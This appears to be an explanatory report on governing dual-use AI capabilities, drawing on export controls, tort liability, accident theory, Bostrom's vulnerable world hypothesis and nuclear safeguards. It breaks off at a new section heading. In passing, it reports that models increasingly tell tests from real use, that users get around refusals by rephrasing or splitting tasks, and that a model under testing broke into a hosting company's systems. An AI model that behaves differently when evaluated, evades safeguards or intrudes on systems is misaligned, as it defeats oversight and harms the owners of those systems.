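# Dual-use AI: judging which capabilities are inherently risky and which can be governed

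## What dual use means and what has to be judged

A dual-use technology can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Most powerful technologies are dual-use to some degree, and governments have spent decades deciding which to leave alone, which to license and which to forbid. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes these decisions harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews the evidence with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that the abilities behind AI's benefits are often the same ones behind its risks. A system that writes working code can also help to write malicious code, and one that summarises scientific papers for a medical researcher might do the same for somebody planning an attack. Abilities vary a good deal in how far rules can contain their harmful uses without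 losing the useful ones.

### Two meanings of the term

In export control, dual use contrasts civilian with military purposes. The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 as an informal forum to coordinate what they would sell to the Soviet bloc. *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a National Academies study of US export policy, explains why they withheld civilian goods as well as weapons. NATO had given up on matching the Warsaw Pact in troops and conventional arms and relied on better technology, so it had to keep that technology from the Pact. CoCom maintained separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. The atomic and industrial lists held the dual-use items, meaning items "not inherently military in character".

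Putting a civilian item on a list took judgement. Under guidance that CoCom drew up in 1978, an item could qualify because it was unique and would significantly help an adversary's forces. It could also qualify if the adversary was so short of such equipment that it could not close the gap in reasonable time if war came. Because this second test depended on the adversary's own supply, the same machine might count as strategic in one decade and ordinary in the next, once the adversary's factories could make it.

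Milling machines, which cut metal to a precise shape, are an example of dual use. A shipyard can use one to make propellers for merchant ships. Between 1982 and 1984, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with eight computer-controlled machines for cutting propellers, in breach of CoCom's rules. The US government held that the machines made Soviet submarines much harder to detect. The National Academies recount that the affair drew attention to how committed each CoCom member was to those rules.

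CoCom ended on 31 March 1994, after the end of the Cold War that had justified it. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started in 1996 with 33 states, including Russia, and now has 42. The members agree on a munitions list and on a dual-use list that ranges from special materials to computers, lasers and aerospace propulsion. Each state decides for itself which exports to allow. Changing the lists requires consensus, which has become a weakness. In 2022 and 2023 the Russian delegation objected to proposals on quantum computers, chip-making equipment and AI chips, and several states wrote their own controls.

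Current law still contrasts civilian and military uses. *Dual use export controls*, a summary on the European Union's legal portal, EUR-Lex, defines dual-use items as those, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes. The US definition is a little wider. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), includes terrorism and weapons of mass destruction alongside military uses in its definition in *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (2013).

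Biologists and research ethicists use the term differently, to contrast helping people with harming them, whether the person doing harm is a soldier, a terrorist or a lone individual. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) describes a "dual use dilemma", in which the techniques that improve medicine could also produce new biological weapons. For example, some vaccines contain a live but weakened virus, and many of the methods for developing them could also help an attacker.

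Taken literally, this second definition covers a lot of ordinary science. The University of California's *Dual Use Research of Concern and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* applies it to any legitimate research whose results could serve both good and harmful purposes. In 2012, US policy therefore singled out a smaller class of research "of concern." The *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, defines this as research whose results one can reasonably expect to be open to direct misuse that poses a significant threat, which excludes remote or far-fetched misuse.

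Each meaning of dual use developed around a different kind of control. A customs officer can stop a milling machine at a border, but knowledge of biology spreads through journals and graduates. The National Research Council thought it futile to expect governments to lock up dangerous biotechnology as they do fissile material. AI involves both physical goods and things that are easy to copy. Export controls can reach the chips used to train large models, but a trained model is a file that someone can copy. Much of the harm people do with AI, such as fraud, also has no military side. For AI, then, the contrast between beneficial and harmful ends is usually more useful, and the civilian–military contrast matters mainly when states deal with one another.

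### Capability, system and use

Arguments about whether AI is dangerous often mix up the technology's capabilities, the systems people build with it, and the uses people make of those systems. Voice cloning software, for example, has the capability to produce new sentences in a person's voice from a recording of them speaking. A company might build that capability into a system such as a speech aid, so that a patient who is losing the power of speech can go on talking in a familiar voice. If a swindler phones a pensioner in a grandson's voice and asks for money, that call is a use.

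The distinction matters because it determines where one can intervene and what benefits would be lost. Laws against fraud already cover the phone call, whatever technology the caller used. The maker of the speech aid can ask for proof that the voice belongs to the patient. Acting on the capability itself means deciding whether anyone should build or release voice-cloning software at all, and deciding against it prevents the speech aid as well as the fraud.

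Bengio and colleagues also separate a system from the model inside it. The model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs, and the system adds other components, such as a chat window, web access or a filter that blocks harmful requests. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models. Their definition of a capability includes how competently something performs a task "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because a model with a web browser and a place to run code can do things it cannot do with only a chat window.

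All of these distinctions are harder to draw for a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks. Developers train such a model on vast amounts of text, images or other data rather than programming it task by task, and it learns patterns that it can apply to all sorts of requests. The resulting capabilities overlap, so there is often no separate harmful part to remove. For example, finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair the program or to break into it. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data. In one experiment cited by Bengio and colleagues, this was ten times more effective against later harmful retraining than defences added after training. However, filtering may also remove useful abilities.

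The use is also hard to know in advance. An EU exporter who wants a licence for a dual-use item has to tell the authorities who will receive it, in which country and for what purpose. Nobody can give those details for a chatbot, because each user decides the purpose when typing a request, and at least 700 million people a week were already using the leading AI systems when Bengio and colleagues wrote. Systems can refuse some requests, but users sometimes get around a refusal by rephrasing the request or splitting the task into smaller steps.

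The system the public uses may differ from the one its developer tested, because other companies build products on the model, retrain it and connect it to new tools. Even without such changes, tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap", and it has become harder to close because models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

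### Frontier models, open weights, agents and governance

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Few organisations can build one, because developing it from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Governments therefore have few companies to deal with, at least while a dangerous capability exists only at the frontier.

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds to an input. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. This lets researchers examine the model, small firms adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and users keep sensitive data on their own machines. But safeguards are easier to remove, the developer cannot watch what people do with the model, and no one can recall every copy. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year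 ahead of the best open-weight ones. If that holds, a company that restricts a new capability may keep it out of open-weight models for only months.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions with little or no human oversight, using tools such as a web browser or a computer's command line. An agent can do parts of a job that a chatbot would only describe to a person, which makes it more useful but leaves people less time to step in when something goes wrong.

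Governance includes the laws, standards, institutions, company rules and technical controls that shape how people build and use a technology. Much AI governance is still voluntary. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they plan to take as their models become more capable. A few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into legal duties. Controls outside the AI can also be useful. A company that makes DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and an employer can require a second proof of identity at login. These measures apply whether or not an attacker had help from a model, though Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence so far of how well most of them work against harms from AI.

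### The question and two ways to get it wrong

Judging a dual-use AI capability means deciding whether governance can make it acceptably safe or whether it would remain seriously risky even if everyone took reasonable care. A wrong judgment can lead to banning a capability that could have been managed, or to relying on rules that can't control the risk.

Export controls have raised the same worry about overreach. In December 2013 the Wassenaar states added "intrusion software" to their control list, meaning programs that defeat a computer's defences to extract data. They wanted to stop Western firms from selling surveillance tools to governments that abuse human rights. Technology companies objected that the wording also covered the tools and exchanges of information that security researchers use to find and repair flaws. They argued that the rule would therefore weaken the countries that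 obeyed it and do little to restrain the others. The rule only required licences, and the same objection would apply more strongly to a ban.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a grimmer example of misplaced trust. It was the first arms control agreement to outlaw an entire class of weapons. It forbids developing, producing and stockpiling them but permits research for peaceful or defensive purposes, so whether an experiment is legal can depend on its purpose. The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the treaty and was among its first signatories. From 1972 until at least 1992, it ran a secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, under civilian cover. By the early 1990s, according to the National Research Council, more than 60,000 people worked in the wider Soviet weapons effort. Banning something therefore does not prevent misplaced trust, and a ban that nobody can check may be the rule people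 are most comfortable trusting even though it deserves their trust least.

Both errors are hard to notice at the time. The harm from an unnecessary ban consists of things that never happen, such as a drug that nobody discovers, so the patients it would have helped don't know to complain. A rule that has failed can appear to work for twenty years. The two errors are not equally reversible. A legislature can repeal a ban, although it cannot recover the lost years, but a developer who has released a model's weights has no equivalent way to undo the release. Timing makes the choice harder. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

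Governments often sort activities into several categories. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in ways that could seriously harm society. Research that might have that result can go ahead only after an independent body has reviewed it. The prohibition doesn't cover purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or individual of concern. One acknowledged gap is that stopping such experiments at every US organisation, including those that use private money, would take further legislation.

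Judging an AI capability starts with a test for what counts as inherently risky and a comparison with nuclear power, which governments have long tried to keep both useful and safe. The next step is to assess whether attackers or defenders gain more from the capability, since this affects which control fits. Any control also has to hold up against people who try to get round it. It makes sense to decide what to permit, restrict or forbid only after these steps.

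This report applies these judgements to four capabilities. Making realistic fakes weakens people's trust in what they see and hear. Making decisions faster than people can follow leaves no time for someone to catch a mistake. Finding software flaws helps whoever gets to a flaw first, whether they repair it or exploit it. The fourth capability is helping with biological weapons, where a single failure could kill the most people. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would give a novice meaningful help with such weapons.

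## Setting a test for "inherently risky"

Fear or past misuse isn't enough to make a capability inherently risky, since kitchen knives would then qualify. For more than a century, US courts have been deciding which activities stay dangerous no matter how carefully people carry them out. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied why serious accidents happen even in well-run plants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered technologies so cheap and destructive that a few malicious users could ruin everyone else. Each approach supplies a test, and the tests give different results for dynamite, realistic fakes and advanced AI agents.

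### Danger that survives reasonable care

Under US tort law, injured people who sue for compensation usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the other side failed to take reasonable care. For a short list of "abnormally dangerous" activities, courts apply strict liability instead, and whoever carries out the activity must pay for the harm it causes, no matter how careful they were. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of rubble from a neighbour's blasting and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger.

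The idea goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case of 1868 in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a nearby coal mine. Under the ruling, people who keep something likely to cause harm if it escapes are liable for the damage when it does. Deven Desai, a professor of business law, cites the case in Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) and suggests that a lawyer could use the same reasoning against a company that loses control of software it meant to keep in an isolated test environment.

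The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises US case law in volumes called Restatements. These are not statutes, but courts often follow them. Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from 1977, lists six factors that a court weighs together. One factor alone is usually not enough. In the table below, the entries for fakes and agents are this report's judgements, not court rulings.

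| Factor in § 520 | Blasting with dynamite | Realistic fakes | Advanced AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| High degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings | Yes | Yes, though mostly to money and reputation | Depends on the tools and access the agent has |
| Likelihood that the harm will be great | Yes, for anyone nearby | Usually limited for each victim | Possible, for instance in an attack on infrastructure |
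| Inability to eliminate the risk by reasonable care | Yes | Partly, since a second check stops many frauds | Yes at present |
| Extent to which the activity is not in common usage | Uncommon | Common | Few firms develop them, but many people use them |
| Inappropriateness to the place | High in a city, low in a quarry | Hard to apply online | Low on a sealed network, higher on a live one |
| Extent to which danger outweighs value to the community | Low, since mines and tunnels need it | Varies with the use | Disputed |

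Section 20 of the Restatement (Third), from 2010, reduces these to two conditions. The more important one is that the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when all actors take reasonable care. The activity must also not be in common usage. Its value and location are no longer separate factors.

A federal appeals court asked that question in 1990, in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid*. A tank car had leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, in a rail yard near Chicago, and the railway wanted the manufacturer that had shipped it to pay regardless of fault. Judge Richard Posner refused because careful maintenance and inspection of the car would have prevented the leak. Blasting differs because some debris may land in an unexpected place whatever precautions the crew takes, as Keith Porcaro (2026) points out in *Advanced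 AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*.

The 2010 test fits dual-use capabilities badly in two respects. First, how common an activity is doesn't measure how dangerous it is. Driving kills far more people than blasting does, yet courts leave it under the negligence rule, partly because nearly everyone drives. Second, whether AI is in common usage depends on which activity one counts. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) observes that only a small number of firms develop frontier systems, which might make development uncommon enough to qualify. Using those systems, however, is now common.

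The other difficulty is the phrase "all actors". Someone who plants a bomb is not taking reasonable care, so a literal reading excludes deliberate misuse, which is the main worry about several AI capabilities. A test for dual-use technology has to assume that the people trying to prevent harm take reasonable care and that some other people intend harm.

### Whether AI developers should pay without fault

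Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, wants courts or state legislatures to add advanced AI to the list. He wrote in July 2026, shortly after a model that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the central question, he argues that some risk to digital infrastructure remains after every precaution, because models are getting better at breaking into computers and their guardrails are bound to be imperfect. He adds that strict liability would spare juries from deciding what reasonable care means in a field that changes so quickly. Porcaro concedes that courts have built the doctrine around physical injury and property damage, while most of the harm from hacking so far has been financial loss and stolen data.

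Weil reaches the same conclusion from negligence law in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024). He argues that a victim who claims negligence must identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and that under current law "don't build it" does not count as one. If nobody knows how to make a model behave reliably, a developer who follows every known precaution can still cause a disaster and not be liable for negligence.

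Two proposals try to specify which AI activities such a rule should cover. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, is not law anywhere. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous and make developers pay for catastrophic harm regardless of fault. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would reserve strict liability for systems that are highly general, capable and autonomous, and apply ordinary fault-based rules to weaker ones. Under that proposal, the combination makes a system dangerous, so a highly capable but narrow system might not qualify.

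Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School defends negligence liability, combined with regulation before harm occurs. One of his main reasons is that AI benefits people other than its developer. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever somebody uses the answer for self-harm, it has a strong reason to make the model refuse, even though most people who ask would benefit from knowing. The developer would bear the full cost of the rare tragedy but capture only a little of the benefit from the other answers. Weil responds that governments can subsidise beneficial AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's incentive to refuse that particular question.

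A narrower rule might avoid this by applying strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. A model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own seems to qualify, but it is less clear whether one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code, does too. These capabilities differ in how much serious harm can be expected from them, and a judge who weighs that harm against the reasons for release is already doing a negligence analysis. Ramakrishnan also rejects Weil's claim that negligence law cannot reach the decision whether to release a model at all. He cites Lord Reid, a judge in a 1951 House of Lords case about a stray cricket ball, who said that people should not play on a ground if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk.

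Very large disasters weaken the incentives under either rule, because a company can't lose more than it has. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than a trillion dollars in assets. It can release a model in a way that carries a 1% chance of a trillion dollars' damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% chance of five trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt it, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, the safer choice might persuade a jury that it took reasonable care. Weil also takes the problem seriously, but proposes compulsory insurance and extra damages in smaller cases, so that companies pay in advance for catastrophes they could never afford.

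Ramakrishnan argues for regulation because the prospect of lawsuits can discourage developers from testing their models and disclosing what they find. A company that discovers a danger in its model has created evidence for a future plaintiff. The prospect of lawsuits may even favour releasing a model's weights openly, which is riskier, because victims will struggle to show that an attacker used a particular open-weight model, whereas a developer that offers a model over the internet can keep logs that would link it to an attack. Negligence law gives developers some reason to avoid the riskier release, but it does not remove the problem. Ramakrishnan therefore wants the law to require developers to investigate risks, and to empower independent experts or officials to check that they do.

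This dispute is mostly about who should pay and which rule produces better behaviour. Ramakrishnan does not deny that serious risk may remain even when people take care, and the size of that risk is one of his reasons for wanting regulation. A capability can therefore be inherently risky even if strict liability is the wrong response to it. Strict liability can also be the right response to a capability that is not inherently risky. *Just Strict Liability* warns that once policy uses "extraordinary" danger as a label, decision-makers can apply it to activities they dislike and withhold it from those they favour. Anyone using the label should be able to explain how the harm would occur despite precautions.

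### How accidents get past careful people

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of a study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, explains one way this happens. It centres on two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that there is little slack, because steps follow quickly in a fixed order and are hard to pause. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a timetable mistake rarely disrupts the whole term.

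Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine into an accident that nobody foresaw. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the design, even if they are rare. More care does not prevent them, partly because each backup or alarm adds another component that can interact with the rest. The two properties also call for opposite kinds of management. Operators need freedom to investigate unfamiliar faults, but a process that leaves no time to think requires drilled responses and central command.

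Because an accident-prone system might still be worth having, Perrow weighed its catastrophic potential, including harm to bystanders and future generations, against what people would lose without it. He would have abandoned nuclear weapons and nuclear power, though nuclear power's later accident record calls the second judgment into question. He would have restricted some shipping and genetic engineering, and tolerated chemical plants, air travel, mining and cars while improving their safety.

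This test classifies dynamite differently than courts do. A blasting charge has few parts and its victims are close by, so it belongs with mining among the things to tolerate. Most fakes also pass, because a person who receives a suspicious call can usually hang up and call back. The risk from an AI agent depends largely on what people connect it to. An agent that books train tickets within a spending limit can do little damage. One that has administrator access to a company's computers and exchanges instructions with other agents could set off a chain of changes that no employee understands in time.

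Researchers at Berkeley studied how some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems with remarkably few serious accidents. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described flight operations on US aircraft carriers in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). Planes land about a minute apart on a crowded deck, with a young crew that changes constantly. Even the most junior sailor on deck can halt the landings if they see something wrong. La Porte and Paula Consolini took up Perrow's management dilemma in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (1991). They found that staff followed rank and procedure in quiet periods but deferred to whoever had the most expertise when the pace rose, so an organisation can switch between the two styles that Perrow thought incompatible.

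Scott Sagan compared both theories with the record of US nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and sided mostly with Perrow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence (probably a bear) and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the wrong bell ring, and the pilots of nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

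The carrier studies establish that good organisation can make accidents much rarer. That matters a great deal where each accident is survivable, but it is less reassuring where one failure would be intolerable. The organisations also had advantages that AI developers mostly lack, including long experience with their equipment and broad agreement that safety came first. AI developers replace their models every few months and race one another to release them. However, the people who deploy software can often choose how tightly to couple it. For example, a company can make an agent wait for approval before it deletes a database, whereas a reactor core keeps producing heat while its operators decide what to do.

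### When a few malicious users are enough

Perrow's theory concerns systems whose operators want them to work. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) also covers people who want to do harm. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most technologies so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a "black ball" is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting more than a decade.

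The argument depends on three features of today's world. States have a limited ability to stop individuals and small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns. Countries have a limited ability to solve problems that require them to cooperate. People's motives vary so much that at least a few would cause destruction even if it greatly harmed them too. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had found an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion, for example by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Because every town has materials like that, banning the method would not have prevented people from using it.

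A few malicious people can make a widely available technology dangerous. Suppose *N* people can use a technology, and each independently has a probability *p* of using it for mass destruction in a given year. The probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a million and a million people have access, that is about 63% a year. If only ten thousand have access, it is about 1%. Real people do not act independently and nobody knows *p*, but limiting access can clearly greatly reduce the risk even if it doesn't improve anyone's motives.

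One objection is that destruction is harder than it sounds. In the 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists and wanted to kill many people, but its attempt to spread anthrax in Tokyo failed. The need for practical skill can be a barrier even when the instructions are available, but a capable AI system might lower it.

Defences may also keep pace with new weapons. People invent vaccines and better locks too, so whether a technology is ruinous depends on what else they have invented by then. Bostrom accepts that defensive technology could help and favours developing it first, but some attacks may have no affordable defence. Civilisation's survival so far is only weak evidence that defences will keep pace, because if it had collapsed, nobody would be here to observe it.

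Bostrom argues that stabilising a vulnerable world might take surveillance of nearly everyone and much stronger global governance. The most serious objection is that a government with those powers could itself become a catastrophe. Bostrom acknowledges this danger and presents the hypothesis as one consideration to weigh, not as a sufficient reason to build such a system. That seems right, because a remote chance of a black ball cannot justify a permanent police state, though it can justify less drastic measures, such as controlling access to a few dangerous materials.

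By this test, dynamite is not inherently risky. It has been cheap for much of its history, and some people have used it to murder. In 1927 a man in Bath, Michigan, blew up a school with dynamite and another explosive, and more than forty people died. But each explosion is local, and killing millions would take an enormous number of bombers. Fakes are cheaper still and have many more malicious users, but a convincing video does not kill a city's population. AI agents are harder to classify because their destructive power depends on what they can access or help someone make. They would come close to Bostrom's case if they supplied the missing skill for a weapon whose other ingredients were already easy to get.

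### Whether the setting decides everything

One objection to these results is that no capability is risky in itself. Dynamite is more dangerous in a school than in a quarry, and an AI agent is more dangerous with access to a power grid than on a sealed network. Courts have reasoned similarly about guns. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), which Ramakrishnan cites, the Oregon Supreme Court required that the danger be "inherent in the activity itself" and not arise from improper use, so selling a gun did not meet this requirement. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) likewise argue that liability rules for AI should depend on the application and its setting.

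The objection is correct about the physical facts, but it assumes that somebody controls the setting. A quarry manager can fence off the site and count the explosives, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't control where the model is used. The relevant setting then includes every place where someone might plausibly use it, not just a safe laboratory.

The range of possible harm matters as well. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that dynamite is very dangerous but causes harm within foreseeable limits, while AI may not. We can calculate a safe distance from an explosive charge, but nobody yet knows how to do the equivalent for an agent that can write code, contact people and spend money. Not knowing the range of harm makes it harder to show that a given setting is safe, though it doesn't prove that the harm will be large.

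### A working definition

A capability is inherently risky at a given time if a risk of serious harm remains after everyone willing to take reasonable care has used the controls then available. This definition accounts for attackers, who will not take such care and whom the tort test overlooks. The controls must already exist and work, so safeguards that researchers hope to invent do not count, but enforceable limits on access do. If a danger persists only because a company neglected an ordinary precaution, the company is negligent and the capability is not inherently risky.

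"Serious" needs a threshold, and any threshold is partly a choice. The Future of Life Institute bill sets it at 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, a billion dollars of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Courts call ordinary blasting abnormally dangerous, but it falls below this threshold because the residual harm is usually small enough for the blaster to pay for. Fakes are harder to fit, since thousands of modest frauds might add up to a large loss that counting only the worst single event would miss.

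A classification can change in either direction. The first Restatement, in 1938, treated flying as ultrahazardous to people on the ground "in its present stage of development", because even a well-built and carefully flown aeroplane might crash. Aircraft and air traffic control improved, and many US courts now require proof of negligence. Ramakrishnan's view of AI has moved the other way. In 2024 he suggested that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought they were emerging and called for urgent regulation.

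For AI, such a change might take months rather than decades. A new safeguard could bring a capability under control, and releasing a model's weights could undo that control in an afternoon. A regulator that classifies a capability should therefore record the date and the controls it assumed, and review the classification when one of those controls fails.

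## Learning from how nuclear power was governed

Nuclear power is a useful comparison for AI because governments have controlled it without banning it, and about seventy years of records let us judge how well those controls have worked. A plant can accidentally release radioactive material, and a state can divert material from its civilian programme to make a bomb. National regulators license and inspect plants to prevent accidents, while international inspectors look for diversion under a treaty. Neither system can replace the other, since a reactor with a perfect safety record can still supply plutonium for a weapon.

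### Preventing accidents

In the United States, nobody may build or run a commercial reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Congress created the NRC in 1974 to take over safety from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry. An applicant must show that specified failures, such as a broken cooling pipe, would not expose the public to dangerous radiation. The NRC stations inspectors at the plants, and operators must report certain faults even if nobody is hurt, so that other operators can check for them.

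*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some propose placing the same burden of proof on AI developers, an approach called "affirmative safety". A developer would have to show that its activities keep certain risks below thresholds fixed beforehand. This is harder for AI because engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from records of many similar pumps, but nobody has comparable records for a model that is a few months old.

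Licensing does not settle who pays if a plant fails. In the 1950s private insurers would not cover the full cost of a bad reactor accident, and companies were reluctant to build without cover. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the industry's liability. Each large plant now carries $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of every large reactor in the country contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Congress decides on any compensation beyond that. After a serious accident, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

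This partly solves the problem that worried both Weil and Ramakrishnan, that a company cannot lose more than it has. The insurance is in place before the accident, and each owner has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants. But the cap is also a subsidy, because victims or taxpayers bear the cost of the largest disasters. Hatz's review includes work by Trout (2024) that treats nuclear liability law as a precedent for catastrophic AI failures. A shared pool might be hard to copy for AI, because it spreads the cost over dozens of similar reactors, while only a few companies develop frontier models.

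Nuclear power's accident record is much better than its reputation. Our World in Data, a research site, estimates that nuclear power has caused about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including those from the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. The figures for coal, oil and gas are about 25, 18 and 3, mostly because of air pollution. At Fukushima in 2011, the evacuation killed far more people than the radiation did. The death toll from Chernobyl is disputed. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months of the explosion in 1986, and a UN-backed assessment in 2005 projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed. Even if nuclear power's true death rate were ten times the estimate, it would still have killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than any fossil fuel.

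Design and regulation account for some of this. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half the reactor core melted, but a thick containment building kept in most of the radioactive material. The Chernobyl reactor had no such building, and its operators had switched off safety systems to run a test. The record weakens Perrow's case for abandoning the technology, though it doesn't refute his claim that such accidents are bound to happen. Abandoning nuclear power also does harm. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha studied Germany's decision to close its reactors after Fukushima and found that fossil-fuel plants replaced much of the lost power, and that most of the resulting cost to society came from deaths due to air pollution.

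### Accounting for material

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and rests on a bargain. The five states that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them for the time being but promised to pursue disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology in return. They also had to accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that civilian material stays in civilian use.

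Such checks are necessary because the same equipment can produce reactor fuel or material for weapons. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to between 3% and 5%. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20% or more, and weapons designers generally want about 90%.

Most of the work of enrichment is done at the lower end of these percentages. Natural uranium contains about 140 other atoms for every atom of uranium-235. Enriching it to 4% removes all but 24 of them, and enriching it to 20% removes all but four. A state with a large stock of reactor fuel, and the machines that enriched it, is therefore well on the way to weapons material. The other route to a bomb is plutonium, which forms in uranium fuel as a reactor runs. A state can separate it chemically from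 the used fuel, which is called reprocessing.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. It also gives estimates of how long a state would need to turn different materials into metal parts for a bomb. The estimates assume that the state has already built the necessary facilities, tested the process and made the bomb's other components.

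| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts for a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of plutonium or highly enriched uranium | As for the metal | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | As for the metal | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

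Inspectors cannot seize nuclear material, so they need to detect its diversion before a state can finish a weapon. They report to the IAEA's board, which can refer the case to the UN Security Council, and negotiations or sanctions take time. Once a state has a bomb, other countries have much less leverage over it. In July 2025 the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that its goal is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. Even a month might be too slow if the uranium is already in metal form. Low-enriched uranium leaves much more time, which is one reason enrichment levels matter so much in negotiations.

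Safeguards resemble a financial audit. The state first gives the IAEA the design of each plant, including its layout and how material moves through it. The IAEA uses this to divide the plant into areas and choose where to measure what enters and leaves each one. The operator keeps accounts for each area and periodically measures everything in it. Inspectors then compare the measured stock with the accounts:

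*material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

Suppose an area starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships out 60 kg. It should now contain 90 kg. If the operator finds only 89 kg, inspectors have to decide whether measurement error could explain the missing 1 kg. They check the operator's figures by counting and weighing items and taking samples. Between visits, they rely on cameras and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals.

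A typical power station is fairly easy to audit because its fuel comes in assemblies that inspectors can count. Reprocessing plants are harder because they handle plutonium as liquid and powder. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A state could try to hide a diversion within that error by taking a little at a time. The IAEA's glossary lists other tricks, such as installing dummy fuel assemblies or borrowing material from another site until the inspectors leave.

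### States that stopped and states that cheated

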